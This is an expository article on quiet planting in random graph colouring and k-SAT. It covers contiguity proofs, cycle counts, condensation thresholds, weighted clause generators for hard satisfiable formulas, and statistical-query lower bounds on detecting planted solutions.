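A cycle of ℓ vertices has (q − 1)^ℓ + (−1)^ℓ(q − 1) colourings, whereas the formula for graphs without cycles would give (q − 1)^ℓ. The cycle therefore multiplies the number of colourings by 1 + δ_ℓ, where

δ_ℓ = (−1)^ℓ/(q − 1)^(ℓ−1).

A null graph contains λ_ℓ = d^ℓ/(2ℓ) cycles of length ℓ on average. Planting weights each graph by Z, which changes the average to λ_ℓ(1 + δ_ℓ). Odd cycles become rarer and even cycles more common. In both models, the counts for different lengths converge to independent Poisson variables.

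Short cycles also explain why a bounded difference is the tightest result that can be proved. A null graph contains any given number of isolated triangles with non-vanishing probability, and each triangle multiplies the average number of colourings by 1 − 1/(q − 1)², which is 3/4 for three colours.

### Counting triangles with three colours

The 2014 theorems cover the case of three colours and average degree 2.5. At this degree, a null graph has 2.5³/6 ≈ 2.60 triangles on average. A triangle has six proper 3-colourings, while a formula that ignores cycles gives eight, so planting reduces the average to 6/8 of its null value, or 1.95.

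The best test based on the number of triangles classifies a graph as planted if it has at most two. It correctly identifies 69 per cent of planted graphs but misclassifies 52 per cent of null ones, so its error rates add up to 0.83, compared with 1 for guessing. Because the average number of triangles does not grow with n in either model, these rates are nearly the same for a thousand vertices as for a million, and the test never becomes reliable.

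Longer cycles add less and less evidence.

| Cycle length | Null mean | Planted mean | Shift in null standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.60 | 1.95 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 4.88 | 5.49 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 9.77 | 9.16 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 476.8 | 477.8 | 0.04 |

Planting adds about one cycle of length 10, but the null count varies by about 22.

### Small subgraph conditioning

Cycles affect Z, but proving contiguity requires showing that nothing else makes Z fluctuate by more than a negligible amount. Bapst and colleagues do this with a technique called small subgraph conditioning, which compares two variances.

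The technique begins with a prediction of Z from the cycle counts C_ℓ. Given these counts, the average of Z/E[Z] is the product over ℓ of

(1 + δ_ℓ)^(C_ℓ) · e^(−λ_ℓδ_ℓ).

The mean square of this prediction is exp(Σ λ_ℓδ_ℓ²), where the sum is over all cycle lengths. If Z/E[Z] has the same mean square, the cycle counts account for all its variance.

That mean square is E[Z²]/E[Z]², and E[Z²] counts pairs of colourings. In a typical pair, each combination of a colour from the first colouring and a colour from the second occurs on about 1/q² of the vertices. Let S be the sum of the squared deviations from 1/q². The number of pairs with a given S falls off like e^(−nq²S/2). But colourings that resemble each other are more likely to be valid in the same graph, which contributes a factor of

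e^(nq²xS/2), with x = d/(q − 1)².

Restricting attention to colourings with nearly equal colour classes leaves (q − 1)² deviations that can vary freely. Summing over them gives

E[Z²]/E[Z]² ≈ (1 − x)^(−(q−1)²/2) = exp[((q − 1)²/2) · (x + x²/2 + x³/3 + …)].

The x^ℓ term is λ_ℓδ_ℓ². The terms for ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 2 would correspond to loops and double edges. They disappear in a more careful calculation for simple graphs, so the two mean squares agree.

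This calculation covers only pairs of colourings that are nearly unrelated. Closely related pairs can dominate E[Z²], because rare graphs with extremely many colourings contain huge numbers of such pairs. Achlioptas and Naor showed that this does not happen for d up to 2(q − 1) ln(q − 1), which gives the first range in the theorems. At higher degrees, Bapst and colleagues count slightly fewer colourings. The new count has almost the same average as Z, but its mean square stays within the required bound when q is large.

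The ratio Z/E[Z] then converges in distribution to the product above, with independent Poisson variables in place of the cycle counts. The limit is never zero, so for small ε almost every null graph has at least ε · E[Z] colourings. Contiguity follows from the inequality between null and planted probabilities.

### Tests that combine all cycle lengths

To use all the evidence in the cycles, a test can add up δ_ℓ(C_ℓ − λ_ℓ) over many lengths. Planting shifts this total by √(Σ λ_ℓδ_ℓ²) null standard deviations. Each term of the sum equals

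(q − 1)² x^ℓ/(2ℓ),

so the sum converges exactly when x < 1, that is, when d < (q − 1)². At x = 1 the terms shrink only like 1/ℓ, and the sum diverges.

Bapst and colleagues state that the sum converges for every d, but their formulas for λ_ℓ and δ_ℓ imply that it converges only for d below (q − 1)². This does not affect their results on contiguity, which concern degrees below this value.

For three colours, the boundary is at degree 4.

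| Cycles up to length | Shift at degree 2.5 | Shift at degree 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.39 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 3.74 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 5.50 |

At degree 2.5, the shift never exceeds 0.57 standard deviations, however many cycle lengths the test includes. At degree 4.5, the test can be made as reliable as one likes by including long enough cycles. But a graph of degree 4.5 has more than 10¹⁷ cycles of length 30 on average, which is too many to count in practice. The formulas also assume that cycles rarely overlap, which would require an astronomically large graph. Belief propagation becomes sensitive to planted colours at the same degree without counting any cycles.

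### Extending the result to any number of colours

The 2014 theorems left a gap below the condensation threshold for small numbers of colours. Three later papers closed it, starting with problems with soft constraints. In soft colouring, an edge between vertices of the same colour multiplies the colouring's weight by e^(−β) rather than ruling the colouring out. Z is the sum of these weights, and planted graphs contain a few edges between vertices of the same colour.

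In 2016, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues measured the difference between the models by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the planted probability to the null probability, taken over planted pairs of a graph and a colouring. They proved that the divergence per vertex tends to zero below the condensation threshold and stays positive above it. The condensation threshold is therefore the information-theoretic threshold, below which no algorithm can recover anything about the planted colouring. The survey *The Computer Science and Physics of Community Detection* (2017) also equates the two thresholds.

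A divergence of zero per vertex is weaker than contiguity, because the total divergence could still grow, for example like √n, and a test might then become reliable on large graphs. In *Charting the replica symmetric phase*, Coja-Oghlan, Efthymiou and colleagues (2017) proved that, for soft colourings with any q ≥ 3 and any β > 0, planted and null graphs are mutually contiguous below the condensation threshold but not above it. Detection and recovery therefore become possible at the same degree, given unlimited computation. Their theorem also covers pairs of a graph and a colouring, as the planting trick requires.

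Contiguity has helped determine when the colours of distant vertices still carry information about the colour of a given vertex. In planted graphs, this happens at exactly the same degrees as on random trees, which are much easier to analyse. By contiguity, the result also holds for null graphs below the condensation threshold.

A year later, in *The replica symmetric phase of random constraint satisfaction problems*, Coja-Oghlan, Kapetanopoulos and Müller (2018) found the limiting distribution of Z for proper colourings, which allow no violations. Their result covers every q ≥ 3 up to the condensation threshold. The limit is the same product over cycle lengths as before, up to a constant factor. This product is almost surely positive, so null graphs are contiguous with respect to planted ones. Its average is 1, so the share of planted probability on rare graphs with extremely many colourings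 tends to zero, and planted graphs are also contiguous with respect to null ones.

Because the limit depends only on the cycle counts, no test can do better on large graphs than one that uses these counts. Such a test can sometimes tell the models apart fairly well. With five colours and average degree 13, just below condensation, the cycle counts together shift by about 2.1 standard deviations between the two models. The best test then errs on roughly 15 per cent of graphs of either kind, and the total variation distance is about 0.7. Planted and null graphs are still mutually contiguous, so the error rate does not fall to zero as the graphs grow.

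The 2018 paper also describes typical colourings locally. Within any fixed distance of almost every vertex of a null graph, a random colouring of the whole graph looks like a random colouring of the surrounding tree alone. The rest of the graph has almost no influence on the colours there, even though long paths connect the tree's outer vertices.

### The different ranges for three and four colours

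The literature gives several upper limits for the range in which planting colourings is quiet.

| Colours | 2014 theorems | Condensation | (q − 1)² | (2q − 1) ln q − 2 ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.77 | 4 | 4 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 6.59 | 8.46 | 9 | 8.32 |
| 5 | 11.09 | 13.23 | 16 | 13.10 |
| 10 | 39.6 | 42.5 | 81 | 42.4 |

The 2014 proof method stops working at degree 2.77 for three colours and 6.59 for four, although nothing changes in the graphs at these degrees. The 2018 theorem extends contiguity to the condensation threshold, which is the true limit. Physicists calculated this threshold to be 4 for three colours and 8.46 for four.

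The formula in the last column is an approximation whose error vanishes only as q grows. For three colours it gives 4.11, which is too high because condensation never occurs above (q − 1)² = 4. The 2008 range up to (2 − ε) q ln q is also meant for large q. With three colours, 2q ln q is 6.59, but null graphs stop being 3-colourable at about 4.69.

Papers on soft colourings add another set of figures, because violations make the planted colours harder to detect. The upper bound on the condensation threshold then becomes

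((q − 1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)))².

With three colours and e^(−β) = 0.1, about 5 per cent of the edges in a planted graph join vertices of the same colour, and the bound rises from 4 to 5.44. For three colours, physicists expect condensation to occur at this bound for every β. For four colours, they expect this only when β is small enough. In proper 4-colouring, condensation occurs at an average degree of 8.46, below the bound of 9.

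### What separates the models above condensation

Above the condensation threshold, the number of colourings Z distinguishes the two models. Almost every null graph has exponentially fewer colourings than the average E[Z]. Planting weights each graph by Z/E[Z], so such graphs are exponentially unlikely in the planted model. Contiguity therefore fails in both directions. *On the number of solutions in random graph k-colouring* (2016) describes condensation as the point from which one can decide whether a graph was planted.

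With three colours, short cycles and the count of colourings both start to reveal planting at degree 4. With four or more colours, there is a range of degrees in which only the count of colourings or something equally global gives a reliable test. For example, with five colours and degree 14, planting shifts all the cycle counts together by about 2.6 standard deviations, so a test based on them misclassifies about one graph in ten, however large the graphs are. Searching for a 5-colouring almost never gives the wrong answer on large graphs, because null graphs of this degree have none, but the search can take exponential time.

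For soft colouring, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues proved in 2017 that below the condensation threshold, two random colourings of the same null graph agree no more than expected by chance. Just above the threshold, they agree more than that, so the colours of distant vertices become correlated.

### Hypergraphs and regular graphs

Ayre and Greenhill (2019) extended the 2014 method to hypergraphs in *Rigid colourings of hypergraphs and contiguity*. Each edge contains k ≥ 3 vertices, and a colouring is valid if no edge has all its vertices the same colour. They proved that null hypergraphs are contiguous with respect to planted ones for every q ≥ 3 colours up to (q^(k−1) − 1) ln q edges per vertex, and almost up to condensation for large q. The first limit is about 228 edges per vertex for ten colours and three vertices per edge.

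The fluctuations of Z again come from cycles, which here are closed chains of edges that share one vertex with each neighbour in the chain. A chain of ℓ edges multiplies the number of colourings by

1 + (−1)^ℓ (q − 1)/(q^(k−1) − 1)^ℓ.

Ayre and Greenhill used contiguity to find the density above which a constant fraction of the vertices in a typical colouring are frozen. Molloy had found the corresponding threshold for graphs, and later strengthened that result by using contiguity instead of exponentially small probabilities.

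In regular graphs, mathematicians also plant structures other than colourings, such as a Hamilton cycle, which visits every vertex once. To plant one in a d-regular graph with d ≥ 3, one draws a random Hamilton cycle and a random (d − 2)-regular graph, and combines them if they share no edge. Each graph then appears with probability proportional to its number of Hamilton cycles. Wormald showed that the result is mutually contiguous with a uniformly random d-regular graph. A random 3-regular graph therefore has the same typical properties as a random Hamilton cycle plus a random perfect matching, a set of edges that pairs up the vertices.

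D'Ascenzo and Michielan used this to study how many edges two independent random d-regular graphs on n vertices can share after relabeling the vertices of one. Lining up a Hamilton cycle from each graph gives n shared edges. Rotating one cycle against the other keeps those n edges and changes which of the remaining edges coincide, which gives n chances to gain a few more. For d = 3, a rotation adds about half a shared edge on average. The best rotation adds on the order of log n/log log n.

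The argument needs contiguity because the edges left over after choosing a Hamilton cycle in a given graph may not look random. In the planted version, these edges are random by construction, except that they must avoid the cycle. D'Ascenzo and Michielan also proved that the best relabelling does much better, with a gain of order n/log n. They didn't need contiguity for this result because they replaced the Hamilton cycle with many short cycles of equal length and proved what they needed for all possible choices of these cycles at once.

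### Why ordinary k-SAT is different

The general theorems of 2016 to 2018 apply to many other problems, provided the constraints meet a symmetry condition. The number of ways to satisfy a constraint after fixing one of its variables must not depend on the value chosen. An edge in 3-colouring meets this condition because, whatever colour one vertex has, the other has two possible colours. So does a clause in not-all-equal 3-SAT, which must contain both a true and a false literal. Whatever value one literal has, three of the four combinations of the other two are allowed. The 2018 paper determined the exact condensation threshold for this problem and its versions with longer clauses. This also gave the best lower bound then known on the satisfiability threshold for any specific clause length.

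An ordinary 3-SAT clause fails the condition. If one literal is true, all four combinations of the other two satisfy the clause, but if it is false, only three do. Variables therefore lean towards true or false to different degrees, and Coja-Oghlan and colleagues expect ln Z to fluctuate more than it does in colouring, where a few short cycles account for all the variation.

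## Quiet planting for satisfiability by weighting clauses

Quiet planting of colourings relies on uniform messages, but the asymmetry between true and false literals in k-SAT makes the messages non-uniform. If every message from a variable in a 3-SAT formula gives true and false probability 1/2 each, a clause holds with certainty when a given literal is true and with probability 3/4 when it is false. Each occurrence of a variable therefore multiplies the odds in favour of that occurrence's sign by 4/3. A variable with eight positive and four negated occurrences has odds of (4/3)⁴ ≈ 3.2 in favour of true, a probability of 76 per cent.

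The number of solutions depends on these counts too. The majority assignment makes more literals true than any other. *Going after the k-SAT Threshold* (2012) examines the effect of raising the share of literals it makes true by a small amount ξ. The expected number of solutions grows by a factor of e^(cξn) for some constant c. Such a rise has probability about e^(−c′ξ²n), but for small ξ the growth in solutions outweighs this low probability. E[Z] therefore comes mostly from rare formulas with unusually lopsided counts, and the typical Z is exponentially smaller. Among typical formulas, the share varies by about 1/√n, which changes ln Z by order √n. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues give the same order in their 2018 paper, whereas in colouring ln Z varies by only a bounded amount.

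*The asymptotic k-SAT threshold* (2013) points out that most solutions lean towards the majority assignment. Two random solutions of the same formula therefore resemble each other, and E[Z²] exceeds E[Z]² by an exponential factor at every density. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan could still use naive planting for long clauses because they proved that ln Z falls short of ln E[Z] by at most φ(k) · n, where φ(k) shrinks exponentially as k grows. A property then carries over from planted to null formulas if it fails with probability smaller than e^(−φ(k)n), but this is of little help for 3-SAT.

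One way to avoid the problem is to change the formulas. *Random k-SAT* calls the pull of the majority "populism" and suggests using regular formulas, in which every literal occurs equally often, because they do not encourage it. In *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT*, Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová instead keep the null formulas unchanged and change the weight of each solution.

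### Weights that make the messages uniform

Let t be the number of true literals in a clause. Each clause contributes a factor w_t, and the weight of a solution is the product of these factors over all clauses. Z is now the sum of the weights. Only the ratios between the factors matter, so one can fix their scale by requiring

sum over t from 1 to k of C(k, t) · w_t = 1.

If every w_t equals 1/(2^k − 1), the weighted total is the ordinary number of solutions, up to a constant factor per clause. Smaller weights for clauses with many true literals make solutions that follow the majority count less.

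Uniform messages reproduce themselves exactly when

sum over t from 1 to k of C(k−1, t−1) · w_t = 1/2.

The left side is the total weight of the combinations in which a given literal is true. The combinations in which it is false then have the other half of the weight, so appearing in a clause no longer makes a literal more likely to be true in the hidden solution.

The same sum is the probability that a literal agrees with the planted assignment when a generator uses these weights. Messages are therefore uniform exactly when literals are balanced, a condition Barthel's and Jia's groups had reached by cancelling the literal bias. For weights proportional to γ^t, the condition is again (1 − γ)(1 + γ)^(k−1) = 1. Jia and colleagues had planted formulas with this γ in 2005, apparently without noticing that such formulas are equivalent to random ones at low densities.

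The generator has four steps:

1. Pick a random half of the variables and plant them as true, and plant the others as false.
2. For each of the αn clauses, choose k distinct variables uniformly at random.
3. For each clause, draw a number t between 1 and k with probability C(k, t) · w_t.
4. Choose t of the clause's k variables at random, and set the negations so that exactly these t literals are true under the planted assignment.

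This procedure multiplies the null probability of each formula by Z/E[Z], where Z is the weighted sum. Averaged over the signs, a clause contributes a factor of 2^(−k) to any assignment's weight, so E[Z] = 2^n · 2^(−kαn). Putting the uniform messages into the formula for ln Z gives the same value. As in colouring, the cavity method then predicts that, up to the density where the weighted solutions condense, the typical Z matches E[Z] on the exponential scale and planting is quiet.

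### The calculation for 3-SAT

For k = 3 the balanced value is γ = 0.618, and (1 + γ)³ − 1 = 3.236. The three weights are

- w₁ = 0.618/3.236 = 0.191
- w₂ = 0.382/3.236 = 0.118
- w₃ = 0.236/3.236 = 0.073

They have the right scale, because 3 · 0.191 + 3 · 0.118 + 0.073 = 1. They also meet the condition for uniform messages, because 0.191 + 2 · 0.118 + 0.073 = 0.5.

The spinodal threshold depends on the correlation ρ between two literals of a clause under the planted assignment. For these weights, ρ = −0.236.

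A variable occurs in 3α clauses on average and shares them with 6α other variables. One round of belief propagation multiplies a small hint about the planted assignment by 6αρ². The correlation enters twice, once because the neighbours' planted values are only weakly related to the variable's own, and once because a clause weakens every message that passes through it. The hint starts to grow at

α = 1/(6ρ²) = 1/(6 · 0.23607²) ≈ 2.991.

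For general k, the threshold is 1/(k(k−1)ρ²). With weights proportional to γ^t at the balanced γ, ρ equals −(1 − γ)/(1 + γ), and the formula simplifies to

α = (1 + γ)^(2k) / (k(k−1)).

Since γ approaches 1 as clauses get longer, this grows like 4^k/k². The satisfiability threshold grows only like 2^k ln 2.

### Thresholds for k = 3 to 6

Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová computed the clustering and condensation thresholds of the weighted solutions numerically. All densities in the table are in clauses per variable.

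| k | γ | Clustering | Condensation (planting is quiet below) | Satisfiability of null formulas | Spinodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.618 | 2.991 | 2.991 | 4.27 | 2.991 |
| 4 | 0.839 | 8.01 | 8.40 | 9.93 | 10.91 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 17.2 | 19.30 | 21.12 | 35.40 |
| 6 | 0.966 | 34.5 | 41.3 | 43.4 | 111.1 |

For k = 4, planting is quiet up to 8.40 clauses per variable. Between 8.40 and 9.93, planted formulas differ from null ones, but null formulas still have solutions, and planted formulas have similar solutions as well as those near the planted assignment. At 9.93 these other solutions disappear. From there to 10.91, a solver has to find the planted solution or one close to it, and nothing guides local search or message passing toward it. This hard region widens quickly as k grows, and for k = 6 it runs from 43.4 to 111.1.

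For k = 3, by contrast, the clustering, condensation and spinodal thresholds coincide at a density of 2.991, far below the density at which null formulas lose their solutions. In balanced 3-SAT, as in colouring with three colours, the planted state grows continuously out of the uniform one. Finding the planted assignment becomes possible and easy at the same density.

A simple count explains why planting cannot stay quiet all the way to the satisfiability threshold. The planted solution has a particular mix of clauses with one, two, three or more true literals. In a null 4-SAT formula, the average number of solutions with the same mix is about

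e^(n(0.693 − 0.0761α)),

which becomes exponentially small above α = 9.11. Beyond this density, almost no null formula has a solution of the planted kind, although it has other solutions up to 9.93. For 3-SAT, solutions of the planted kind disappear from null formulas at 3.78 at the latest. Solutions drawn uniformly condense later than the weighted ones, at 3.86 for k = 3 and 9.55 for k = 4, but they lean towards the majority, and the generator does not produce them.

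### Solutions that solvers had never found

Quiet planting lets researchers study unusual solutions of large random formulas. Theory had long predicted that dense formulas have solutions with frozen variables, but, as in colouring, the solutions that heuristic solvers found for formulas with more than about 10,000 variables had no frozen variables. For k = 6, the planted solution freezes at a density of 37.7, where planting is still quiet. Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová planted 6-SAT formulas with 100,000 variables and found a frozen core in the planted solution at densities of 38 and above. Because these formulas are equivalent to null ones, the result also supports the prediction for ordinary random formulas.

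The planted solution is typical of the weighted solutions, but not of all solutions. A second experiment used a 4-SAT formula with 100,000 variables and 8.2 clauses per variable, a density at which planting is quiet and the weighted solutions form clusters. A random walk started at the planted solution and visited assignments in proportion to their weights. It stayed near that solution throughout the weighted run, but soon moved far away when it continued without the weights.

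The formula and its solutions were the same in both parts of the walk, so violated clauses cannot have trapped it. Paths of solutions connect the planted region to the rest, but they are so rare under the weights that the walk almost never takes them. Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová call this an entropic barrier, as opposed to an energetic one, where every path violates many clauses.

Energetic barriers do not require frozen variables either. Wang, Yin and colleagues proved this in *Single-Variable Connectivity in Random k-SAT* (2026) for uniformly drawn solutions when k is large. In a narrow range of densities, the solutions split into distant regions, and any path of single flips between two regions violates a number of clauses proportional to n. Yet one can reverse any variable of a typical solution in O(ln n) flips without ever violating a clause.

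### The disagreement over balanced 3-SAT

The threshold of 2.991 seems to contradict the experiments of Jia and colleagues, in which WalkSAT and zChaff took exponential time on balanced formulas with 5.5 clauses per variable. At this density, each round of weighted belief propagation multiplies a small hint by 5.5/2.991 ≈ 1.84. With 600 variables, the most in those experiments, a random assignment has a chance correlation of about 4 per cent, positive or negative, with the planted one. Five rounds would multiply this by about 21. With a million variables, amplifying the chance correlation to a similar size would take about eleven rounds.

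Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová conclude that simulated annealing and belief propagation with decimation should solve balanced 3-SAT easily at every density. Above a density of 2.991, the uniform state is unstable, so weighted messages or a weighted random walk drift to the planted assignment without crossing a barrier. Below 2.991, the formula is equivalent to a null formula so sparse that annealing finds a solution in time proportional to n. These are predictions from the stability calculation, not measured running times.

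Both findings can be right, because they concern different algorithms. WalkSAT, zChaff and Survey Propagation treat all satisfied clauses alike. Ordinary solutions and near-solutions that follow the majority far outnumber balanced ones, so an unweighted search spends its time among them. Weighting the clauses avoids this, but choosing the weights requires knowing how the generator works. The experiments support the claim that balanced formulas are hard for the solvers of 2005, but the threshold calculation counts against the stronger claim that they are hard in general.

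*Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) credits Bogdanov and Qiao with proving that an algorithm based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, efficiently recovers planted assignments from a number of clauses proportional to n. The algorithm works whenever pairs of literals in a clause are correlated, as they are at γ = 0.618. Balanced 3-SAT therefore cannot be hard at every constant density. The result as stated does not specify the constant, so it does not settle whether balanced 3-SAT is hard at a density of 5.5.

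### Weights that make 3-SAT hard

For k = 3, the balanced weights are those of Barthel's generator, with one of them left free. If w₂ is the free one, it can range from 0 to 1/6. The correlation between two literals is then ρ = −2w₂, and the spinodal threshold is

α = 1/(24 w₂²).

| Choice of weights | w₂ | Clauses with two true literals | Clauses with three true literals | Spinodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
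| Planted solution and its complement | 0.167 | 50% | 0 | 1.5 |
| γ = 0.618 | 0.118 | 35% | 7% | 2.99 |
| Spinodal equals satisfiability | 0.099 | 30% | 10% | 4.27 |
| Closer to XOR | 0.050 | 15% | 17.5% | 16.7 |
| Closer still | 0.033 | 10% | 20% | 37.5 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 25% | none |

A planted formula contains the solutions that a null formula would have had anyway and the solutions close to the planted one. It is hard only if a solver can find neither kind. The first kind does not exist above a density of 4.27, and local search and message passing cannot find the second kind below the spinodal threshold. Both conditions can hold only if the spinodal threshold exceeds 4.27, which requires w₂ to be below about 0.099.

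Barthel and colleagues had estimated from an approximate calculation that the hard region begins when 7.7 per cent of clauses have three true literals. The clustering, condensation and spinodal thresholds separate close to this point, at about 7.3 per cent. But a formula with slightly more such clauses is still easy for weighted algorithms, because its spinodal threshold remains below 4.27. A hard region opens only when the share reaches about 10 per cent. Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová could not distinguish the separation point from γ = 0.618 within their numerical precision, and they found no theoretical reason for the coincidence.

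Results from simulated annealing agree with this pattern at both ends of the table. Barthel and colleagues found solutions easily with it when they planted a solution and its complement, but got stuck when the weights were close to XOR. Schwardt and Budich's TSAT reached only about 1,500 variables on the mixture in which 20 per cent of clauses have three true literals. At the density of five that they used, this mixture is well inside the predicted hard region.

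Hard 3-SAT formulas are planted XOR formulas in which some clauses have two true literals and so give wrong equations. Straightforward linear algebra fails even when only a small share of the equations are wrong, because it needs about n correct ones. If 10 per cent are wrong, 1,000 randomly chosen equations are all correct with probability 0.9^1000, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. The solver cannot remove the wrong equations first, because it cannot tell from the formula how many literals in each clause are true under the planted assignment.

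In 2012 Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová considered these formulas and a closely related family from 2006 the hardest known satisfiable 3-SAT benchmarks. The 2006 family also starts from XOR formulas with a little nonlinearity, and every variable occurs in the same number of clauses. Regular formulas of this kind are more compact, since a variable that occurs only once makes a random formula larger but not harder.

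### Proofs for the weighted model

In 2012 it was a conjecture that planted and null formulas are equivalent up to condensation. Earlier second-moment calculations had proved that the weighted Z matches its average on the exponential scale up to 2.574 clauses per variable for k = 3 and 7.313 for k = 4. Achlioptas and Peres had introduced weights of the form γ^t for such calculations to prove lower bounds on the satisfiability threshold.

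Coja-Oghlan and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2018 for these weights and every k ≥ 3. Weighted solutions meet the symmetry condition that ordinary k-SAT fails, because the total weight is the same whether a literal is fixed as true or false. Planted and null formulas are therefore mutually contiguous below the condensation threshold. This remains true when the planted formula is paired with its planted solution and the null formula with a solution drawn in proportion to its weight. The table of thresholds lists numerical estimates of this condensation threshold.

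Under the general theory, the two kinds of formula also become distinguishable with vanishing error above condensation, but the proof needs an additional convexity condition that the 2018 paper does not establish for weighted k-SAT. Counting the solutions with the planted mix of clauses gives a result for part of this range. Above 3.78 for k = 3 and 9.11 for k = 4, an exhaustive search for such a solution succeeds on planted formulas and fails on almost all null ones. The 2018 paper also proves that the condensation threshold is never above the spinodal threshold, so for k = 3 it is at most 2.991.

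The satisfiability thresholds in the table are predictions too. Wang and colleagues credit Ding, Sly and Sun with proving the predicted threshold exactly, but only for sufficiently large k. Some cavity predictions have needed correction. For ordinary solutions and large k, clustering in the sense of reconstruction was supposed to begin at

(2^k/k) · (ln k + ln ln k + c)

with c close to 1. Wang and colleagues proved that c is about 0.871, and that the value near 1 marks the density at which most variables become rigid.

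No theorem shows that the formulas between the satisfiability and spinodal thresholds are hard for every efficient algorithm. The cavity argument covers only algorithms that get stuck in the uniform state, and Gaussian elimination on XOR formulas does not get stuck there.

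## Clause distributions that hide a solution from efficient algorithms

Above the satisfiability threshold, exhaustive search can almost always tell a planted formula from a null one, because the planted formula has a solution and almost every null formula has none. Efficient algorithms may need far more clauses. Feldman and colleagues point out that about n ln n clauses make the planted assignment the only solution, but for some clause distributions the best known efficient algorithms need n^(k/2). The number of clauses m = αn therefore grows here as a power of n, and the aim is to find the exponent that efficient algorithms need.

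### Distribution complexity

Feldman and colleagues define a generator by a distribution Q over truth patterns. A pattern assigns each of the k literals in a clause +1 if the planted assignment makes it true and −1 if it makes it false. The generator picks k variables at random, draws a pattern from Q and chooses the negations that produce it. In naive planting, Q gives every pattern except all-false the same probability.

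For a set S of positions in the clause, the Fourier coefficient of Q is

Q̂(S) = 2^(−k) · sum over y of Q(y) · (product of yᵢ over i in S).

The coefficient of S is 2^(−k) times the average product of the scores in S. In a null formula all patterns are equally likely, so this average is zero for every non-empty S. The distribution complexity r is the size of the smallest non-empty S with a nonzero coefficient.

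| 3-SAT generator | Average score of one literal | Average product of two | Average product of three | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1/7 | −1/7 | 1/7 | 1 |
| Balanced, γ = 0.618 | 0 | −0.236 | 0.292 | 2 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The first non-zero average in each row determines r.

With four literals per clause, r = 3 is possible without XOR. Feldman and colleagues give an example in which 37.5 per cent of clauses have one true literal, 37.5 per cent have two, 12.5 per cent have three and 12.5 per cent have four. The average score of a literal is

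0.375 · (−1/2) + 0.375 · 0 + 0.125 · (1/2) + 0.125 · 1 = 0.

The product of two scores averages zero in clauses with one or three true literals, so its overall average is 0.375 · (−1/3) + 0.125 = 0. The average product of three scores is 1/4, so r = 3.

As in 3-SAT, only XOR formulas reach r = k if the planted assignment satisfies every clause.

The weighted belief propagation of Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová corresponds to the low end of this scale. Its messages are uniform exactly when r is at least 2. When r is at least 3, the spinodal threshold is infinite, so the number of clauses has to grow faster than n for the planted solution to become easy for belief propagation.

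### What a statistical algorithm sees

To prove that algorithms need many clauses, Feldman and colleagues restrict how an algorithm can use them. In the statistical query model, which Kearns introduced in learning theory, an algorithm never sees a clause. It chooses a function h that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible clause, and receives an estimate of the average of h over the generator's clauses. If the true average is p, the estimate may be off by up to

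max(1/t, √(p(1 − p)/t)).

This is roughly the error from averaging over t actual clauses, so t represents the size of the formula. The error can take any value within this margin, even the least helpful one.

Majority vote fits the model because it uses only the share of clauses that contain a given variable and the share that contain its negation. Versions of spectral methods, simulated annealing, gradient descent and most convex optimisation also fit.

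A stronger version lets h take L different values and evaluates it on one fresh random clause at a time. With L = 2, the algorithm learns one bit per clause. With L as large as the number of possible clauses, it reads each clause in full and the restriction disappears. Feldman and colleagues prove that an algorithm that detects planting with probability at least 2/3 must make m evaluations, where

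m · L ≥ c · (n/ln n)^r

for some constant c. At one bit per clause, this requires almost n^r clauses. With L = n^(r/2), it requires almost n^(r/2), the figure usually quoted because it matches the best general algorithms. For r = 3 and 10,000 variables, the two figures are 10¹² and 10⁶, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The result also limits convex programs, whatever method solves them. Suppose a program assigns each clause a bounded convex function, and the minimum of the average function is lower by a constant margin under the planted distribution than under the null distribution. The program must then have at least about n^(r/2) dimensions.

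### Why single averages reveal so little

An example with the XOR generator for 3-SAT shows where n^r comes from. Take a guessed assignment and ask in what share of clauses it makes an odd number of literals true. In a null formula the answer is 1/2. In a planted formula it is

(1 + u³)/2,

where u is the share of variables on which the guess agrees with the planted assignment minus the share on which it disagrees. With 10,000 variables, a random guess has u of about 0.01, which shifts the answer by half a millionth. Seeing such a shift takes about 10¹² clauses, or n³. A guess with u = 0.1 would produce a shift a thousand times as large, but fewer than one guess in 10²² is that good.

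The proof shows that no other query does much better. For any query h, the difference between its planted and null averages is a polynomial in the planted values of the variables. When Q is expanded into its Fourier coefficients, every term of degree below r drops out. The remaining terms are spread over the roughly n^r products of r variables, so the polynomial typically has size n^(−r/2). By a standard concentration inequality, it exceeds a constant times (ln q/n)^(r/2) for at most about a 1/q fraction of planted assignments.

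One can therefore answer every query with its null average. If t is at most a constant times (n/ln q)^r, this answer is within the permitted error for all but a fraction 1/q of the possible planted assignments. Each query rules out only that fraction, so the algorithm needs about q queries. Polynomially many queries are not enough, because q can grow faster than any power of n while the bound on t shrinks by only logarithmic factors.

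### Algorithms that match the bound

An algorithm with the actual clauses can do better than n^r by comparing pairs of clauses. The occurrence test for naive formulas compares the signs of two occurrences of one variable. For larger r, the algorithm can look for two clauses that contain the same r variables in correlated positions and compare the products of those variables' signs. A formula with m clauses has on the order of m²/n^r such pairs, so they begin to appear at about n^(r/2) clauses.

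Finding the solution requires pairs of clauses that share only r − 1 variables. If two 3-XOR equations share two variables, adding them leaves an equation in the two remaining variables. These new equations form a problem with two variables per constraint, which the semidefinite program that Bogdanov and Qiao used can solve. A formula with 10,000 variables and a million clauses has about 90,000 pairs that share two variables, or nine for every variable. With 50,000 clauses it would have only about 225, far too few to connect the variables.

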